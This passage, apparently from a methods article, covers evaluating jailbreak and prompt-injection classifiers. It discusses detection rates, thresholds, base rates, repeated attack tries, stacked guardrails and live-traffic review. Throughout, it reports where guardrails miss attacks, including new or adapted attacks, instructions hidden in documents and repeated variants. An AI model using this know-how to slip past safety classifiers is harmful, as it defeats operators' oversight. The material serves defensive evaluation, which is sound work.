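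Logs of flagged inputs overrepresent the attack families that the classifier detects best, so operators can't take the mix directly from them. If harmful requests and jailbreaks were equally common, 77% of the attacks that Llama Guard 3 flagged would be harmful requests. Using 77% as π_f would give an overall detection rate of 82%, when the true rate is 63%. Dividing each family's flagged count by its measured detection rate corrects the bias, but the result is very unstable for a family that the classifier hardly ever flags.

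The range also assumes that every real attack belongs to a tested family. If a share u belongs to none of them, and the classifier detects a fraction D_tested of the rest, overall detection lies between (1 − u) × D_tested and (1 − u) × D_tested + u. With 20% of attacks outside the tested families and 63% detection within them, overall detection could be from about 50% to 70%.

### Attacks from new sources

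Tests on unfamiliar data give some idea of where in that range the true figure might lie. The linear probes that Fomin trained for *When Benchmarks Lie* did worse on datasets left out of their training than in ordinary cross-validation.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another, although the figures in each pair come from somewhat different samples. Detection also varied between language models, with the Llama probe catching 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a collection of instructions planted in tool output, and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B catching none. A good result on one unseen dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will do on another. The threshold with the highest F1 also varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

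The default threshold of 0.5 makes the Llama probe look better than it is. At that threshold it flagged 71.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 48.5% for Prompt Guard 2, but it also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. Fomin then set the probe's threshold to match each product's false-positive rate.

| Attacks | Prompt Guard 2, 0.4% FPR | Probe, 0.4% FPR | Llama Guard 3, 3.0% FPR | Probe, 3.0% FPR |
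|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Instructions hidden in documents | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

At a 0.4% false-positive rate, the probe leads Prompt Guard 2 only on plainly harmful requests, which Prompt Guard 2 is not designed to detect. On indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates, the table shows that the probe leads Llama Guard 3 but trails Prompt Guard 2, although Fomin claims in the summary that it leads both.

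Two features of the test may favour the products. The probe had never seen the dataset under test, while Meta may have trained its classifiers on some of these public collections. The password-extraction prompts also all contain the same system prompt, which tells the model to guard a password and appears in none of the purely benign datasets. Prompt Guard 2 received this system prompt along with the attack, so it may have scored 100% just by flagging the system prompt.

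In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young reports that all ten guardrail models did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

However, these figures are accuracies, and the two sets have different proportions of benign prompts. The public set contains 800 attacks and 500 benign prompts, while the new one contains 135 attacks and 10 benign prompts. A guardrail that lets almost everything through classifies most benign prompts correctly, which raises its accuracy much more on the public set than on the new one. The published totals are enough to calculate the detection rates, with a small uncertainty about how each model classified the 10 benign prompts.

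| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection, public | Detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 8B loses 26 points of accuracy but detects about the same share of attacks in both sets. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however, detect a much smaller share of the new attacks. Young gives separate accuracies for nine models. The detection rate falls by about 18 points or more for five of them, and by at most about 12 points, possibly not at all, for the other four.

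The new set can't replace a sample of real attacks. It is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young concedes that it may favour styles of attack that the researcher expected to succeed. In the test, NVIDIA's guardrail answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses. No curve shows this kind of failure, and an operator has to decide what happens when a guardrail returns no verdict.

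### A fixed threshold while the attacks change

Operators usually choose a threshold once and keep it as new attacks appear. To imitate this in *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas set a threshold for each of three detectors so that it flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts, then applied the thresholds unchanged to other inputs. The thresholds were very low, between 0.004 and 0.028. Each cell below gives the share of attacks flagged, followed by the share of benign inputs flagged.

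| Test inputs | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the calibration source | 45.2%; 1.0% | 46.8%; 1.0% | 16.3%; 1.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 86.4%; 1.3% | 99.0%; 16.6% | 91.7%; 19.6% |
| Documents with harmful instructions | 35.0%; 39.7% | 78.3%; 14.5% | 10.0%; 2.7% |
| Documents with harmless-sounding instructions | 30.7%; 39.7% | 30.7%; 14.5% | 3.3%; 2.7% |
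| Benign prompts with suspicious words | no attacks; 46.0% | no attacks; 19.2% | no attacks; 13.0% |

At thresholds with the same nominal false-positive rate, detection ranges from 3% to 99%, and the actual false-positive rate ranges from 1% to 46%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 catches nearly all jailbreaks but also flags a sixth of the benign prompts in the same collection, so the result is not 99% detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

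Detection gets worse when the threshold is reset to give a 1% false-positive rate on the benign documents. ProtectAI v2 then misses 98% of the harmful instructions and 99% of the harmless-sounding ones, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 misses 68% and 96%. ProtectAI v2 fails because it ranks the documents badly. Its AUROC on them is below 0.5, which means it usually scores a benign document higher than one containing an attack.

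Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge of the same inputs. At its fixed threshold, it missed 80.5% of the harmless-sounding instructions and flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents. Its AUROC was 0.909, so the high miss rate was largely due to where the threshold was set. An operator targeting a 1% false-positive rate could have lowered the threshold and caught more.

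How to interpret the results for harmless-sounding instructions depends on the detector's purpose. One example is an instruction to translate the answer, placed at the end of a document by someone other than the user. Biswas counts this as an attack because it changes the model's task, but some of these texts may fall outside what Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch. The documents also come from a single benchmark, with 60 harmful instructions and 150 harmless-sounding ones, so the exact rates may not carry over to other documents.

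### Several tries at one request

Attackers who adapt to a detector can get more attacks past it than any fixed test set shows. Even an attacker who doesn't adapt may send several variants of the same request, and needs only one to pass.

The worst-variant curve measures detection in that situation. It counts a seed as detected only if the classifier flags all k of its variants:

W_k(τ) = share of seeds whose lowest-scoring variant scores at least τ

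The evaluator keeps the lowest of the k scores for each seed and draws the curve from those scores. Each seed then contributes one score, so if the seeds are independent, the error band for independent inputs applies, with n equal to the number of seeds.

If the classifier has an independent 90% chance of flagging each try, the chance that it flags all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This estimate is usually too low, because some requests are easy to recognise in almost any form and others are hard in most forms, so the tries that get through tend to be concentrated on the same seeds. In the extreme case, the classifier always flags 90% of the seeds and never flags the others, and the chance of flagging every try stays at 90% however many times the attacker tries.

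Most cases probably lie in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success per try vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). They studied harmful answers from language models, but the same mathematics applies to a classifier's misses. If the chance of a miss follows this distribution, then

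W_k = product over j from 0 to k − 1 of (β + j) / (α + β + j)

The table compares the three cases. The middle column uses α = 0.4 and β = 3.6, which gives an average miss rate of 10%.

| Tries per seed | Same chance for every seed | Chances vary between seeds | A tenth of seeds always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 25% | 90% |

All three classifiers have the same ordinary detection rate, so that rate alone can't predict what happens over repeated tries. Two classifiers could also switch rank, as two attack methods did in one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, where the method that succeeded less often on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

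The Beta model still assumes that tries at the same request are independent, given the request's difficulty. An attacker who learns from each blocked try violates this assumption, and detection could then fall below the 35% in the first column.

An evaluator with more than k variants per seed can use all of them instead of picking k. If the classifier misses e of a seed's n variants, the chance that it flags all of k variants drawn at random is C(n − e, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the equivalent formula for the chance of at least one success and credits it to Chen and colleagues. For a seed with 20 variants and two misses, the chance that the classifier flags all five of five randomly drawn variants is 55%. Raising the observed 90% detection rate to the fifth power gives 59%, and this shortcut overstates detection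 on average.

The worst-variant curve leaves out what an operator can learn from blocked attempts. If one account sends nine flagged requests within a few minutes, a system that tracks accounts can treat that pattern as a warning and act before the tenth request.

### Precision and base rates

An operator also needs to know how many flags will turn out to be real attacks. This depends on the base rate q, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Out of all inputs, a share q × D are attacks that the classifier flags, and a share (1 − q) × F are benign inputs that it flags. Precision is therefore

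precision = q × D / (q × D + (1 − q) × F)

Suppose a classifier has a detection rate of 0.98 and a false-positive rate of 0.0124. The table shows what happens to a million inputs.

| Attacks among the inputs | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98,000 | 11,160 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9,800 | 12,276 | 0.44 |
| 0.1% | 980 | 12,388 | 0.07 |

With the same classifier and threshold, precision falls as attacks become rarer. Test sets often contain about as many attacks as benign prompts, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to precision in a service where attacks are rare. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for even half of the flagged prompts to be real attacks.

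Evasion lowers precision further because it reduces the number of detected attacks but not the number of false alarms. If real attackers use a transformation that cuts detection from 98% to 30%, precision at a 0.1% base rate falls from 7% to about 2%.

Cárdenas and Baras point out that when attacks are a tiny share of events, as in network intrusion detection, a detector can catch every attack with a 1% false-positive rate and still produce a huge number of false alarms. For such cases they propose the B-ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the share of flags that are false alarms, with a separate curve for each assumed base rate. Operators who don't know their base rate can still see how the trade-off changes across a plausible range.

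They also ask designers to state the unit of analysis along with the expected likelihood of an attack. For a guardrail, the unit might be a prompt, a window of text, a tool output or a whole agent task. If an agent task has 50 tool outputs and one contains an attack, the base rate is 2% by output and 100% by task. The false-positive rate also changes with the unit, so all the figures in the formula must use the same unit.

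Attackers can change the base rate by attacking more or less often. In one of Cárdenas and Baras's examples, a detector flags 75% of attacks and 50% of normal events. If the operator acts on its reports with a probability of 4/5 and otherwise assumes there is no attack, the error rate is

(1/5) × q + (4/5) × (0.25q + 0.5(1 − q)) = 0.4

for every value of q. The attacker gains nothing by changing q, but 40% is a high error rate, and the calculation treats a false alarm as being as costly as a missed attack.

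### Detection and harm

A missed attack does harm only if the language model complies and no other safeguard stops the result. The share of attacks that do harm is

(1 − D) × (share of missed attacks that work on the model) × (share of those that later safeguards let through)

As with Qi and colleagues' product, the second share has to come from the attacks that the classifier missed.

A detector that mostly caught attacks which would have failed anyway would prevent much less harm than its curve suggests. Biswas tested for this by sending the instructions hidden in documents to two small Qwen models with no other defence. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 41% of the instructions worked. ProtectAI v2 had missed 68% of all the instructions, and 38% of those it missed worked, so 26% of all the attacks both got past the detector and succeeded. Of the attacks it caught, 46% would have worked.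 The confidence intervals for the success rates of caught and missed attacks overlap for every detector and both models, so Biswas found no evidence that any detector mainly caught or mainly missed the effective attacks.

The result also depends on how one judges success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three ways of judging the same kinds of attack on three open models. For requests translated into languages with little training data, the success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a known refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

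A low success rate per try gives limited protection if the attacker can try again. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2. In their main test, none succeeded by either of the measures above, but when they collected 100 answers to each request, the judging model counted half of the requests as successful. Some of these may be errors by the judge, which has many more chances to make one when there are 100 answers to assess. A classifier with fixed scores makes the same decision on a text every time, so an attacker can keep sending the model a text that has passed once.

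How much other safeguards reduce harm depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Shire and Kim note that operators can stack several guardrails around one model. In Biswas's test, ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 104 of the 150 harmless-sounding instructions. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 48% of the attacks. The published totals don't show how much the misses overlap, so the true figure could be anywhere from 39%, with the least possible overlap, to 69%, if the misses are identical. To find the combined rate, the evaluator has to record both guardrails' decisions for each attack. The same is true for benign inputs, because an input is blocked if either guardrail flags it.

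### Reviewing live traffic

Some of the missing quantities can only come from the service itself. The operator can draw random samples of flagged and unflagged inputs and have people label them. Suppose the classifier flags N_flag inputs and passes N_pass, and reviewers find that a share a of the flagged sample and a share b of the unflagged sample are attacks. The estimated detection rate is

D = a × N_flag / (a × N_flag + b × N_pass)

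The share a is the precision. The same labels can be used to estimate the base rate, the false-positive rate and the mix of attacks in this service.

Missed attacks are rare among unflagged inputs, which makes the detection rate hard to estimate. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, flags 13,000 of them, and finds 70 attacks in a sample of 1,000 flagged inputs. That suggests it detected about 910 attacks. Reviewers then read 3,000 of the 987,000 unflagged inputs and find no attacks. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged inputs, or 987, could still be attacks. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 100%, before counting the uncertainty in the 910. To raise the lower limit to 90%, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged inputs and find no attacks.

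Reviewing only the inputs that score just below the threshold takes less work but can miss most of the attacks that the detector missed. The attacks that got past the detectors in *Confidently Wrong* had average scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds. An operator can sample some score ranges more heavily, as long as every unflagged input has a known chance of selection and the estimate weights each sampled input by the inverse of that chance.

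Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label one benign input in 1,000 as an attack, they will report nearly 1,000 missed attacks per million inputs even if there were none. They may also miss the same well-disguised attacks that the classifier missed. They can't tell whether a blocked attack would have worked, because the language model never answered it. Reviewers also have to read users' private messages, which may limit how much an operator can sample.

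The total number of flags is much easier to collect, but Shire and Kim point out that the flag rate can change because of either the false-positive rate or the share of attacks. With the classifier from the previous example and a base rate of 0.1%, about 1.3% of inputs are flagged. A rise to 2.3% could mean that attacks had grown to 1.1% of traffic, or that the false-positive rate had grown from 1.24% to about 2.2%, for example after an update of the underlying model. A small labelled sample of the flagged inputs would distinguish the two.

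Live samples come only from attackers who are using the service now, so operators still need constructed attacks to test how the classifier would do against ones that nobody has tried on it yet.

### What a published curve should state

A reader can apply a curve to another service only if its publisher states how it came about. The most important facts are these.

- **The classifier:** its version, any preprocessing, the rule for combining several scores into one, and how the evaluator counted outputs without a usable verdict.
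- **The attacks:** the sources and number of seeds, the transformation families and their strength, the variants per seed, and how many variants failed the check on intent.
- **Possible overlap with training data:** whether the developer could have trained on the same seeds, datasets or families.
- **Detection:** a curve for each family next to the curve for the original seeds, and the weights behind any pooled curve.
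- **Benign inputs:** their sources and number, the target false-positive rate, and the realised rate on inputs that did not set the threshold, including hard and transformed ones.
- **Uncertainty:** the interval or band, the method behind it, and whether it treats the seed or the variant as the independent unit.
- **Repeated tries:** the worst-variant curve for a stated k. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar recommendation for attacks on language models, and ask that comparisons allow each method the same number of responses.
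- **Base rate:** the unit of analysis, and precision at several plausible shares of attacks.
- **Harm, if the publisher makes claims about it:** the language model, the definition of success, the judge and its measured error rate, and any other safeguards in place.

Publishers can supply much of this as a table of unrounded scores with seed and family identifiers. Readers can then recompute the curves for their own thresholds, weights and number of tries, and the publisher doesn't have to release the text of any attack.
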